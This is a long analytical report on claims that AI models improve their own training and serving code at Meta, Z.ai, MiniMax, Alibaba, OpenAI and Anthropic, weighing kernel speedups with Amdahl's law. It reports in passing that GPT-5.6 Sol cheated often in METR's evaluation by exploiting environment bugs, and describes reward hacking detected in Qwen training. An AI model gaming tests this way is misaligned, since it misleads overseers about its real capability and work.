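KernelEvolve tests a version by running it and the PyTorch code on the same inputs and comparing the results. Profilers, programs that measure how a chip spends its time, show why a version is slow, and a language model turns their output into advice for the next attempt. An ordinary program writes the code for these tests, so the model that proposes a kernel doesn't also write the code that times it. Meta's engineering post describes the correctness check as "bitwise", which would mean the results must match exactly. The paper describes a looser test that accepts small rounding differences. This is more plausible for kernels that combine several steps, since combining steps often changes the rounding.

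A database stores the code, score, test results and parent of every attempt. A search that crashes can resume where it stopped, and a new search can start from the best kernel for a similar operation.

### Kernel speedups and their baselines

The paper's most detailed example is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along the record of a user's actions to pick out patterns. PyTorch's standard version runs five kernels, three of which only rearrange data. After 300 search steps, KernelEvolve had a two-kernel version that leaves the data in its original order. On an Nvidia H100, with the input size Meta uses in production, this version took 0.149 milliseconds, compared with 0.342 for PyTorch's.

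The search needed repeated testing to find a fast version of this kernel. It scored each version by the inverse of its running time. The first drafts reached about 2,000, and the best version scored 6,889. If the scores are runs per second, which fits the final timing, the first drafts took about half a millisecond and were slower than PyTorch.

But engineers already knew a faster way to do the same calculation in PyTorch, which is to present it as a two-dimensional convolution so that it can use a better-tuned library. Against this workaround, the gain on the H100 falls from 2.3 times to 1.6 times. It also varies widely between chips:

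| Chip | Speedup over PyTorch's standard version | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

Speedups are largest on MTIA, probably because its libraries are younger. A large speedup can therefore reflect a weak baseline as much as an excellent kernel. The new kernels are also specialised. On the H100, the convolution kernel took twice as long as the workaround when given a much larger input that the search had not targeted. Meta keeps the library versions and uses them where they are faster.

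Some of KernelEvolve's headline speedups shrink under production conditions. The paper's summary lists a 2.5-times speedup for part of a ranking model called InterFormer, but the detailed measurements show gains that large only for small batches. The speedup settles at 1.2 to 1.4 times for batches of more than 512 examples, and Meta's production batches contain 1,024. Another kernel, which shortens users' event histories, is 9.8 times as fast in one test but only twice as fast in Meta's production benchmark.

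KernelEvolve also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks from Stanford. When the benchmark appeared in February 2025, the best model managed 4% on the hardest tasks against PyTorch's compiler, according to Clark in the AI newsletter *Import AI 439*. The paper presents the 100% as a test of correctness. Meta's post also claims that every kernel was faster than its PyTorch reference, but neither document lists the speeds. In a separate test of 160 basic PyTorch operations on three kinds of chip, all 480 kernels were correct, but not all were fast. Among the six whose searches the paper shows, the addition kernel ended at 0.7 times PyTorch's speed.

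Meta also claims that KernelEvolve cuts development time from weeks to hours. This is plausible because the system can test hundreds of versions without supervision, but neither the paper nor the post includes a timed comparison with engineers doing the same job. The estimate also excludes the work of preparing documents for a new chip.

### Why 17 times and 60% can both be true

The paper's largest reported speedup is 17 times, for one kernel on MTIA. The kernel computes the backward pass of RMSNorm, an operation that rescales numbers between layers. The paper gives this result only in its summary, without timings or input sizes.

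The whole-model gains are much smaller. Meta reports over 60% more inference throughput for Andromeda, an ads model, on Nvidia GPUs, which is impressive because the old version already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. It also reports over 25% more training throughput for an unnamed ads model on MTIA, but doesn't specify the baseline. The kernel with the 17-fold gain can't explain the Andromeda result, since it runs on a different chip and is used for training.

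By Amdahl's law, making an operation that takes 2% of the running time 17 times as fast increases throughput by only 1.9%.

The law also gives a rough idea of how much of Andromeda must have changed. With 60% more throughput, the time per request falls to 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its earlier value. If the new kernels were on average twice as fast as the old ones, the old ones must have taken 75% of the running time to save that much. At four times as fast, they would have taken 50%, and at 17 times, 40%. This assumes that the kernels run one after another and that all the time saved comes from making them faster. Better kernels can also free memory for larger batches or avoid trips to the CPU. Still, a gain of 60% almost certainly required changes to a large part of the model's work. Meta hasn't published which kernels it replaced or how much time each one took.

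By contrast, the kernel that Google improved took only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Ads models contain many unusual operations that standard libraries don't cover, so a system like KernelEvolve has more places to save time.

### What the paper shows for Llama

KernelEvolve's work on Llama is the closest it comes to improving a model that also writes its kernels. The paper reports speedups for two components of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A plain version of attention became 4.6 times as fast, and a combination of PyTorch's built-in attention and the layer that follows it became 3.3 times as fast.

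Both figures appear only in the paper's overview of results. The detailed case studies are all about advertising, so the paper doesn't give the input sizes or chips used in the Llama tests. Engineers have spent years developing fast attention kernels, and beating a plain version by 4.6 times would be much less impressive than beating one of those. The paper also gives no speedup for Llama as a whole and doesn't report that Meta uses these kernels to serve it. It doesn't specify whether Llama or an outside model such as Claude wrote them.

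### Does KernelEvolve improve itself?

KernelEvolve clearly passes one of the three tests for recursive self-improvement, that of staying in use. According to Meta's post, it optimises code that serves trillions of requests a day, and the paper reports that it produces kernels for hundreds of production models.

KernelEvolve uses AI to improve AI infrastructure, but it mostly fails the test of whether the change affects the system that made it. A faster ads model lowers Meta's costs and may increase its revenue, but it doesn't make Claude, GPT-5 or Llama any faster or better at writing kernels.

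KernelEvolve is part of a larger project. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to ads models, runs training experiments over days or weeks and learns from the results. KernelEvolve then makes the resulting models run faster. Together, the two systems could automate much of the work of improving ads models, but engineers still approve the agent's plans and computing budgets, and the agent is allowed to work only on the code for ads ranking.

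There is stronger evidence that KernelEvolve's memory makes it better at finding the next improvement. *Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a controlled study of searches that could draw on earlier ones. These searches reached a target speedup about ten times faster and used 52% fewer tokens per valid solution.

That makes the system better at improving kernels without requiring a new language model. But the gain comes from the stored solutions, not from the faster ads models, and stored solutions help most when the next problem resembles an old one. Liao and colleagues also found a trade-off between reusing earlier work and exploring. A search that starts from a good kernel may stay close to it and miss a better design.

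They nevertheless call the process a concrete form of recursive self-improvement, because each solution raises the baseline for the next. A higher baseline alone doesn't meet the stricter definition, and reaching a known target in a tenth of the time is only partial evidence that the system has become better at finding improvements.

Meta's engineering post also describes a more direct loop, in which the company uses records of past searches to train smaller models that specialise in kernels. Better models should then write better kernels and produce better training data. This would come much closer to self-improvement, because the model that writes the kernels would change. But the post gives no results for these models, and the July 2026 revision of the *KernelEvolve* paper still lists this kind of training under future directions.

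## Z.ai and MiniMax: models that work on their own serving and training code

The language models that write Meta's kernels gain little from them, because most of those kernels run ads models. Two Chinese companies have used language models to work on software for serving or training the same model or a related one. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used GLM-5.3 to help build the service that runs a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax used an internal version of M2.7 in the research that produced M2.7. Both companies presented this work as an early form of self-improvement, though Z.ai added that it is still far from the full form.

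### Z.ai's new service

In September 2026, Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, presented the company's work on the GLM-5.3-Flash service. The model runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Z.ai went from first running the model on these chips to serving all its production traffic in two weeks, and end-to-end throughput rose 3.2-fold over that period, according to a Chinese press account, Wallstreetcn's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*.

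The job was difficult because the chips have limited memory and slow connections, and their software lacked some kernels and much of its documentation. The model also had a new design and had to handle images and texts of up to a million tokens.

Much of the work went into saving memory, so that each chip could handle more conversations at once. Z.ai split the model's matrices across the chips in each machine, stored caches in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and used a technique called ReplaySSM, which saves memory by doing extra computation. It also used separate groups of chips to encode images, process the user's text and generate the answer, so that it could schedule each stage independently.

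### Dense feedback

An agent powered by GLM-5.3 worked on this system alongside the engineers. Z.ai's main idea for making the agent useful was "dense feedback", which means giving it many specific test results instead of one overall score.

If a change makes throughput fall by 20%, an agent can't tell from that number alone which part of the software is at fault, whether its current theory is wrong, or what to test next. Experienced engineers know when to examine a timeline of the chips' activity, when to test one component alone, and which outputs to compare. Z.ai's team turned this experience into checks that the agent could run. With them, the agent can check whether a calculation is correct, find where the time goes when the system is slow, and run experiments to see whether an idea for an improvement works in that setting.

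Z.ai's team found that such feedback has to be closely tied to the specific problem, quick to obtain and possible to test objectively. If it isn't, more logs and measurements can make it harder for the agent to decide what to do.

AlphaEvolve can work from a few scores because it makes thousands of attempts at a small, well-defined problem. A service that spans many machines can fail in far more places, and a full test takes much longer, so each attempt has to draw on more information. Someone must first build the checks that provide this information, and Z.ai hasn't published how much engineering time that took.

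### Three repairs

The first repair corrected wrong results on long texts. GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a type of attention that keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size matrix instead of storing results for every earlier token. The system divides very long texts among several chips, which then combine their matrices. The chips did these calculations in TF32, a number format that keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so each step added a small rounding error, and the errors grew with the length of the text.

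A rounding error in TF32 is at most about 0.05%. If 100 successive steps all erred by that much in the same direction, the result would be about 5% off. Real errors partly cancel out, but when they don't, the program keeps running, so the fault is easy to miss. The agent ran the same calculation along different paths through the code, compared the results and traced the difference to the way the system passed on and combined the matrices.

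According to Wallstreetcn, Flash Linear Attention, a public library of attention kernels, has merged the fix as pull request 1180, where anyone can read and test the code. The merge is good evidence that the fault was real and the fix was sound, but it doesn't show how much of the work the agent did without help.

The second repair removed a delay caused by two data transfers that were supposed to run at the same time but did not overlap properly. In one, cached results move from the chips that process the user's text to the chips that generate the answer. In the other, a library called DeepEP sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. The agent noticed the problem, which added more than 30% overhead in some cases.

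It followed the chain of function calls from Python into C++ and found that the cause was Python's global interpreter lock, which allows only one thread to run Python code at a time. C++ code can release the lock while doing its own work, but the code for transfers within a machine did not release it soon enough, so the cache transfer had to wait. Releasing it earlier reduced the overhead. Reflection's engineers had a similar problem with Beam, where a kernel blocked communication that should have run at the same time.

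For the third repair, Z.ai reports that the agent made a decode kernel, which helps generate the answer token by token, 1.71 times as fast, cutting its running time by 42%. If the kernel took up a fifth of the serving time (a made-up figure for illustration), the whole service would become about 9% faster.

These repairs alone can't explain the 3.2-fold gain. The first corrected results and wasn't meant to increase speed. Removing a 30% overhead makes a system at most 1.3 times as fast. Even if the decode kernel had taken up all the remaining time, which is impossible, the two speed repairs together would make the system only about 2.2 times as fast. The rest of the gain must have come from other changes, probably including the memory savings, and the agent may have made some of those changes too.

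### How much the agent contributed

Accounts differ on how much of the work the agent did. Tang attributed most of it to the agent, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Wallstreetcn describes a smaller role, in which the agent analysed bottlenecks, proposed improvements and made some of the code changes. Eastmoney's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) credits the agent with designing, debugging and optimising the whole serving system. A record of who wrote each change would settle the question, but Z.ai hasn't released one.

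Z.ai measured the 3.2-fold gain against its own first working version, on chips with immature software. First versions on new hardware are usually slow, and engineers would have sped this one up without an agent, though perhaps not in two weeks. Z.ai did not compare the agent's work with that of engineers doing the same job without it. Google's 23% gain, by contrast, improved on a rule that experts had already tuned.

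The company reports that hardware utilisation and cost per token are now close to those of mainstream Nvidia systems. That would be more impressive than the tripling, because Nvidia's systems are a mature baseline, but outsiders can't check it. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Z.ai did not name the chipmaker or publish throughput or power figures when it released GLM-5.3-Flash.

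There is better evidence that the model can handle heavy use. It ran anonymously as Ox-Alpha on two outside platforms, OpenCode and OpenRouter, and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. That is about 120 million tokens per second, or 1,200 per accelerator if the entire cluster took part. The total probably includes users' input, which chips process much faster than they generate output, so these rates are not a useful measure of efficiency.

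### Tang's "minimal loop"

Chinese media called the project China's first publicly disclosed case of recursive self-improvement in production. But Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still a long way off, and that what had appeared was a minimal loop in which the model optimises the system that serves it.

Even this loop is not quite closed, because GLM-5.3 sped up a different, smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Serving that model more cheaply doesn't make GLM-5.3 better at repairing code, although Z.ai could use the savings to run more agents or train the next model.

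Tang suggested a more direct route in his post about the project. Every infrastructure problem that an agent solves comes with tests, so Z.ai can reuse it as a training exercise for later models. The company seems to have begun training models on this kind of work. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing capacity, describes a training environment for GLM-5.3 with computing clusters, internal documents and code, where the model has to find and fix bottlenecks. If such exercises make the next GLM better at infrastructure work, the loop would pass the test that the Google and Meta cases leave open. Z.ai could show this by giving successive models the same repairs under the same conditions, but it has not published such a comparison.

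### MiniMax's 100 rounds

MiniMax released M2.7 in March 2026 and called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The best-known evidence is an experiment in which M2.7 worked on agent code (MiniMax calls it a "scaffold") for programming tasks. M2.7 ran for over 100 rounds without human intervention. In each round, it studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold, reran the tests and decided whether to keep or undo the change.

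According to MiniMax (2026), M2.7 searched for better sampling settings, which control how random a model's word choices are and how strongly it avoids repetition. It also wrote more specific working instructions, such as to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it, and added a check that detects when the agent is stuck in a loop. These changes affect the agent's code and settings, not the model's weights (its parameters) or the way MiniMax trains it.

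MiniMax reports that performance on its internal tests rose by 30%, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A scaffold that started at 50% would reach 65% in the first case and 80% in the second. The company also doesn't disclose the starting score or the test problems, or make clear whether the model that used the scaffold was M2.7 itself.

A larger problem is that the same kind of test may have guided the search and produced the final score. After 100 rounds of keeping whatever scores higher, some of the improvement will come from luck or from fitting those particular problems. When Google used AlphaEvolve to find a tiling rule, it guarded against this by holding back half the matrix shapes until the end. MiniMax doesn't report holding back any problems. Researchers have run more controlled tests of agents that rewrite their own code, but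 those results can't confirm MiniMax's 30% improvement.

### A share of the research team's work

MiniMax's reinforcement learning team also used M2.7 in its daily work, which was closer to the model's own training. A researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which then searches the literature, prepares data and starts the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads logs, investigates unusual measurements, fixes code and adjusts the configuration. Researchers set the goals and make the major decisions. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), states that an internal version of M2.7 wrote all the code for the workspace where the agent operates.

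The agent can affect the training process by changing the code and settings of training runs, though the weights still change through ordinary runs that people have planned. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* attributes improvements in the training process to "autonomous optimization loops", but the 100-round experiment that ran autonomously changed only a scaffold, and people were involved in the work on training runs.

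MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the team's workflow, but doesn't say whether it counted hours, tasks or steps. If the figure means working time, and the agent's share now takes no time, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 1.4 to 2 times. The true gain is probably smaller, since people have to review the agent's work and experiments still need time on the chips.

Many of the practice attempts used in training begin with the same text. MiniMax's training system processes this shared text once instead of once per attempt, which makes training up to 40 times as fast, according to the technical report. MiniMax doesn't credit M2.7 with this speedup, and the report contains no comparable figure for training code that M2.7 wrote.

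MiniMax doesn't separate the effect of M2.7's work from the rest of the project either. It writes in the report's introduction that the gains from M2 to M2.5 to M2.7 already reflect self-evolution. It later notes that the largest gains came where it had added new kinds of training data, and that data would be enough to explain many of them. The clearest way to measure the agent's contributions would be to train a version of M2.7 without them, though this would be expensive.

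MiniMax calls M2.7's score on MLE Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions from OpenAI, the most direct evidence of the model's capacity for self-evolution. M2.7 had 24 hours to train models for the competitions and could learn from notes on its earlier attempts. It won medals in 66.6% of them on average over three runs, up from 51.5% for M2.5. But M2.7 was improving small competition models, not itself. Although its medal rate rose during each run, keeping the best of many attempts tends to raise the score even if later attempts are no better than the first.

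In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka reasonably treats the 30% gain and the workflow estimate as examples of how MiniMax uses its model, because outsiders don't have enough detail to reproduce them. He still finds them noteworthy because the model is working on infrastructure that later runs will use. M2.7 is now available for download, so anyone can test its programming ability, but those tests won't show how much it contributed to its own development.

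### Why Alibaba's kernel test is different

In May 2026, Alibaba announced that its new model, Qwen3.7-Max, had made a kernel ten times as fast after 35 hours of unattended work. The test was a programming task that Alibaba gave to five models, not a case of a model improving its own infrastructure, although the company described it under the heading "Self-Evolving in the Wild".

Qwen3.7-Max's task was to speed up an attention kernel in SGLang, an open-source serving program, on a chip from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor company. Its training had not included this type of chip, and it had no documentation for it. It started with a task description, the existing kernel and a program for testing new versions. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the model tested 432 versions, redesigned the kernel several times and was still finding improvements after 30 hours.

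Under the same conditions, Z.ai's older GLM 5.1 made the kernel 7.3 times as fast, Kimi K2.6 made it 5.0 times as fast, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 times, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1 times. No model changed itself, and Alibaba Cloud doesn't report that it now uses the winning kernel to serve Qwen. The rival models' speedups suggest that the original kernel left a lot of room for improvement on this chip.

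The Qwen team describes that original kernel as SGLang's standard version, written in Triton, while Alibaba's corporate announcement calls it the chip manufacturer's official version, which sounds like a much stronger baseline. TechNode (2026) reports a tenfold gain in "inference speed", but the test measured only one kernel, not the whole service. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that no independent benchmark has confirmed the result.

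The test is still useful because it comes close to the comparison that Z.ai and MiniMax lack. An older and a newer Qwen model worked on the same kernel with the same evaluator, and the newer one found far larger improvements. However, the test covered only one kernel, and Alibaba doesn't attribute the newer model's skill to any infrastructure that the older one improved.

The same announcement has a better example of Qwen3.7-Max working on training. Alibaba used the model to look for reward hacking, such as attempts to find the answers on GitHub, during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Over more than 80 hours, the model added 13 detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. Cleaner rewards could well produce a better model, but Alibaba gives no error rate for the rules and doesn't compare training results with and without them.

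## OpenAI: Codex models at work on their own training and serving

Since early 2026, OpenAI's engineers have used the company's coding agent, Codex, to work on the software that trains and serves its models. Codex consists of agent code and whichever OpenAI model runs inside it. Some of those models also have "Codex" in their names, so it isn't always clear which model did a given job. OpenAI has published more figures on this kind of work than Z.ai or MiniMax, including one for the cost of a whole serving system, but it measured all the efficiency gains itself.

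### GPT-5.3-Codex: help without a measured gain

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), early versions of the model helped the team train and deploy later ones.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It tracked patterns in the model's behaviour during training, proposed fixes and built programs that let people compare the new model with earlier ones. Engineers used it on the agent code, where it found the cause of low cache hit rates. An agent resends its whole history to the model with every request, so a low hit rate means the chips repeat a lot of work. They can reuse earlier calculations only if the start of the text is unchanged. After the launch, the model adjusted the number of GPUs to match surges in traffic.

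OpenAI gives no figure for the time or computing power this work saved. It made GPT-5.3-Codex 25% faster for users, but credits this to improvements in its infrastructure and serving software and doesn't say whether Codex made them. Many employees said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier, which is evidence that the way they worked changed but doesn't show how much sooner the model was ready.

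### GPT-5.5: dividing the work on a chip

The first measured gain came with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A GPU processes requests from many users at once, and some requests are much longer than others. OpenAI's software used to split requests into a fixed number of chunks and spread the chunks across the GPU's cores.

Splitting every request into the same number of chunks wastes time when the requests differ in length. Suppose a chip has eight cores and receives one request with 80 units of work and another with 8. If the software splits each request into four chunks, four cores get 20 units each and the other four get 2 each. The chip needs 20 units of time, and half its cores are idle for the last 18. If the software instead splits the long request into seven chunks and leaves the short one whole, the chip finishes in about 11.4 units.

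Codex analysed several weeks of production traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work to suit that traffic. The rules made token generation over 20% faster, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The baseline was OpenAI's working system, whereas Z.ai's was an untuned first version. But OpenAI's system had used a simple rule, a fixed split, and engineers might have found a better one by studying the same traffic.

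It is also unclear whether the 20% refers to the speed of one user's answer or to the output of the whole chip. If it refers to the whole chip, each token would need about 17% less chip time. Users may not have noticed a difference, because OpenAI aimed to serve the more capable GPT-5.5 at the same speed per token as GPT-5.4.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: kernels and a 20% saving

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, comes in three versions: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described how Sol had worked on the system that serves it.

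Sol looked for calculations in the forward pass that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It also rewrote production kernels, and OpenAI says it did so autonomously. The rewrites and Sol's other kernel improvements together reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%.

If cost is proportional to chip time, the same chips can now do 25% more work. By Amdahl's law, if the new code was on average twice as fast as the code it replaced, the old code must have taken 40% of the chip time. A speedup of 23%, which Google reported for its Gemini kernel, would not have produced a 25% gain even if Sol had applied it to everything. Sol must therefore have found some much larger speedups or removed a good deal of work.

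OpenAI doesn't specify the baseline for the 20% saving. The saving is impressive if engineers had already tuned the kernels for GPT-5.6. If Sol started from kernels written for an earlier model, part of the saving may come from the routine work of adapting them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also doesn't report how much its engineers contributed.

OpenAI had prepared Sol for this job by training it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages the company maintains. It also invested in tools for testing the results, such as FpSan, an open-source program that helps engineers check whether a kernel's arithmetic is correct. OpenAI hasn't published how many of Sol's kernels failed these checks.

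### A better draft model

Sol also improved a small model that helps it generate text. In speculative decoding, this "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. If the main model accepts several of them, it produces several tokens in roughly the time it would otherwise take to produce one.

The gain depends on how often the draft model guesses correctly. Suppose it proposes k tokens at a time, and the main model accepts each with probability a, as long as it has accepted the ones before. The main model always adds one token of its own, so the average number of tokens per pass is

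1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 70%, each pass yields about 2.8 tokens. At 78%, it yields about 3.2, or 17% more. (These rates are invented, and the formula ignores the time that the draft model itself takes.)

Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and inputs. It also launched and monitored the model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work raised what OpenAI calls token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

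This task suits an agent well because, in the standard form of the technique, the main model rejects bad guesses, so a poor draft model wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse. The task also involves both training and serving, since Sol trained a draft model to make Sol itself cheaper to run.

OpenAI gives no separate figures for two other kinds of work. Sol analysed traffic to find better ways of distributing requests between sites, between copies of the model and within each copy. OpenAI says this "dramatically" reduced costs. Sol also tested settings for different types of request, such as how many to process together and how to split the model across chips. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb for these settings because there were too many combinations to try systematically.

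### Sol trains Luna

At the launch, OpenAI also presented a case in which Sol post-trained a full model, Luna. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and teaches it particular skills and behaviour. A researcher used a short prompt in Codex to tell Sol to find the right configuration, choose GPUs, start the training script and check that the run was working.

An OpenAI researcher said at the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Another employee, Jason Liu, later gave a more modest account, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. He said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol adapted it to the smaller model and ran the job. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

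That is a useful saving in skilled labour, but it is one employee's estimate, not a timed comparison. It also differs in kind from Google's 1%, because Sol saved people time setting up the run, and OpenAI doesn't claim the run itself needed less computing.

### The self-improvement tests

OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 to measure how well its models can do AI research. It combines the results into an "RSI Index", short for recursive self-improvement. Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the index and four of the tests behind it:

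| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Kernels (KernelGen 1P) | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| Small-model training (NanoGPT) | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| Post-training (PostTrainBench Lite) | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes the tests. The debugging test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the kernel test, an agent must write a correct kernel for OpenAI's own hardware that runs faster than a baseline. It may not use shortcuts such as moving the calculation to another processor or faking the timing.

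The NanoGPT test is the easiest to interpret. An agent gets one H100 GPU and code that trains a small language model, and has to make the model reach a given quality in less time. The score is the fraction of training time saved. Sol saved 9.69%, which made training about 1.11 times as fast as the baseline. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes it 3.6 times as fast. Sol did much better than GPT-5.5, but the smaller Terra beat it.

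In the post-training test, an agent has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open-source model at mathematics, programming or using software tools. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100% means matching the version that the model's developers trained to follow instructions. Sol averaged about 50%. OpenAI found that its models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and sometimes tuned their work too closely to the test.

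The system card also describes a fifth test, made up of 72 machine-learning competitions. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines the tests into the index. The index can't be a simple average of all five because, given the other published scores, Luna would have needed about 105% in the competitions. OpenAI must therefore weight or rescale the tests, or combine a different set.

Sol's 16.2-point lead is therefore hard to translate into practical terms, and it doesn't mean that research goes 16% faster. Outsiders also can't rerun the debugging and kernel tests, because these use OpenAI's private code and hardware.

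GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took the same tests. It scored 78.05% in debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, four more than Sol. This is still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in self-improvement. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT, but its system card shows the scores for the other four tests only in charts. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave out the self-improvement tests, including the index.

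METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, examined Sol before its release. It tried to measure how long a software task can be, in human working time, before the model fails more often than it succeeds. But Sol cheated unusually often, such as by exploiting bugs in the test environment. When METR (2026) excluded those attempts, it estimated 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard this as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

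The cheating is also relevant to Sol's kernel work, since reward hacking can produce kernels that only look fast or correct. If OpenAI measured the 20% saving on real traffic, it is less likely to be affected than the kernel test, because a fake speedup would not reduce the bill.

### The automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

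Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. That number counts running time, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

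The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing capacity grew a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the increase.

There are also signs that agents solve infrastructure problems. Several teams held office hours for researchers having trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped the sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. This evidence is modest but harder to inflate than a token count, because researchers presumably stop asking colleagues for help only when they can get it elsewhere.

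OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI system classified sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed to do the task. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could inflate the success rates if those sessions failed more often than the rest.

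Agents can succeed more often and still be too unreliable to leave alone on some tasks. Suppose they go from completing 30% of day-long tasks to completing 50%. Someone who needs them to succeed four times out of five still can't give them a day-long task. That stricter standard is more relevant for unsupervised work on a training run, where an unnoticed mistake can waste days of computing on thousands of chips.

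### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's measured efficiency gains are all in serving. Token generation became over 20% faster for GPT-5.5, serving costs fell 20% for GPT-5.6, and the new draft model improved token generation by more than 15%. For training, OpenAI describes work that agents did and estimates some of the labour saved, but it has not published any reduction in the time or computing its own training runs need.

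The two gains for GPT-5.6 can't simply be multiplied, because the draft model helps only with generating answers, not with reading the user's text, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the 20% cost saving already includes some of the draft model's effect. If the gains were independent and applied to all the work, the same chips would serve about 1.44 times as many tokens (1.25 × 1.15).

Sol fits the definition of recursive self-improvement better than most of the earlier cases because it improved the code that runs Sol itself. GLM-5.3 worked on a smaller related model, and Meta's system worked mostly on ads models. OpenAI used the new kernels in production. The saving also helps research to some extent, since more efficient serving lets OpenAI run more agents on the same chips. It could also reduce the compute needed to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

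On the kernel test, Sol scored about twice as high as GPT-5.5, which provides part of the comparison that Z.ai and MiniMax lack. But OpenAI deliberately trained Sol to write kernels, which alone could explain the difference. OpenAI has published nothing that connects Sol's greater skill to the improvements Codex made for GPT-5.5.

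## Anthropic: a training-code test, internal figures and METR's outside assessment

OpenAI has published gains for particular parts of its serving system. Anthropic has published less about specific improvements to the software behind Claude and more about the overall speed of its research. It gives every new model the same optimisation test, measures how much of its code Claude writes, and in 2026 let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for this conclusion from the public version of METR's assessment.

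### The same test for every model

With each release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

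If the original program took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 69 seconds. Mythos Preview's lead over the researcher looks smaller when measured in time saved, which is nearly 59 minutes compared with the researcher's 45.

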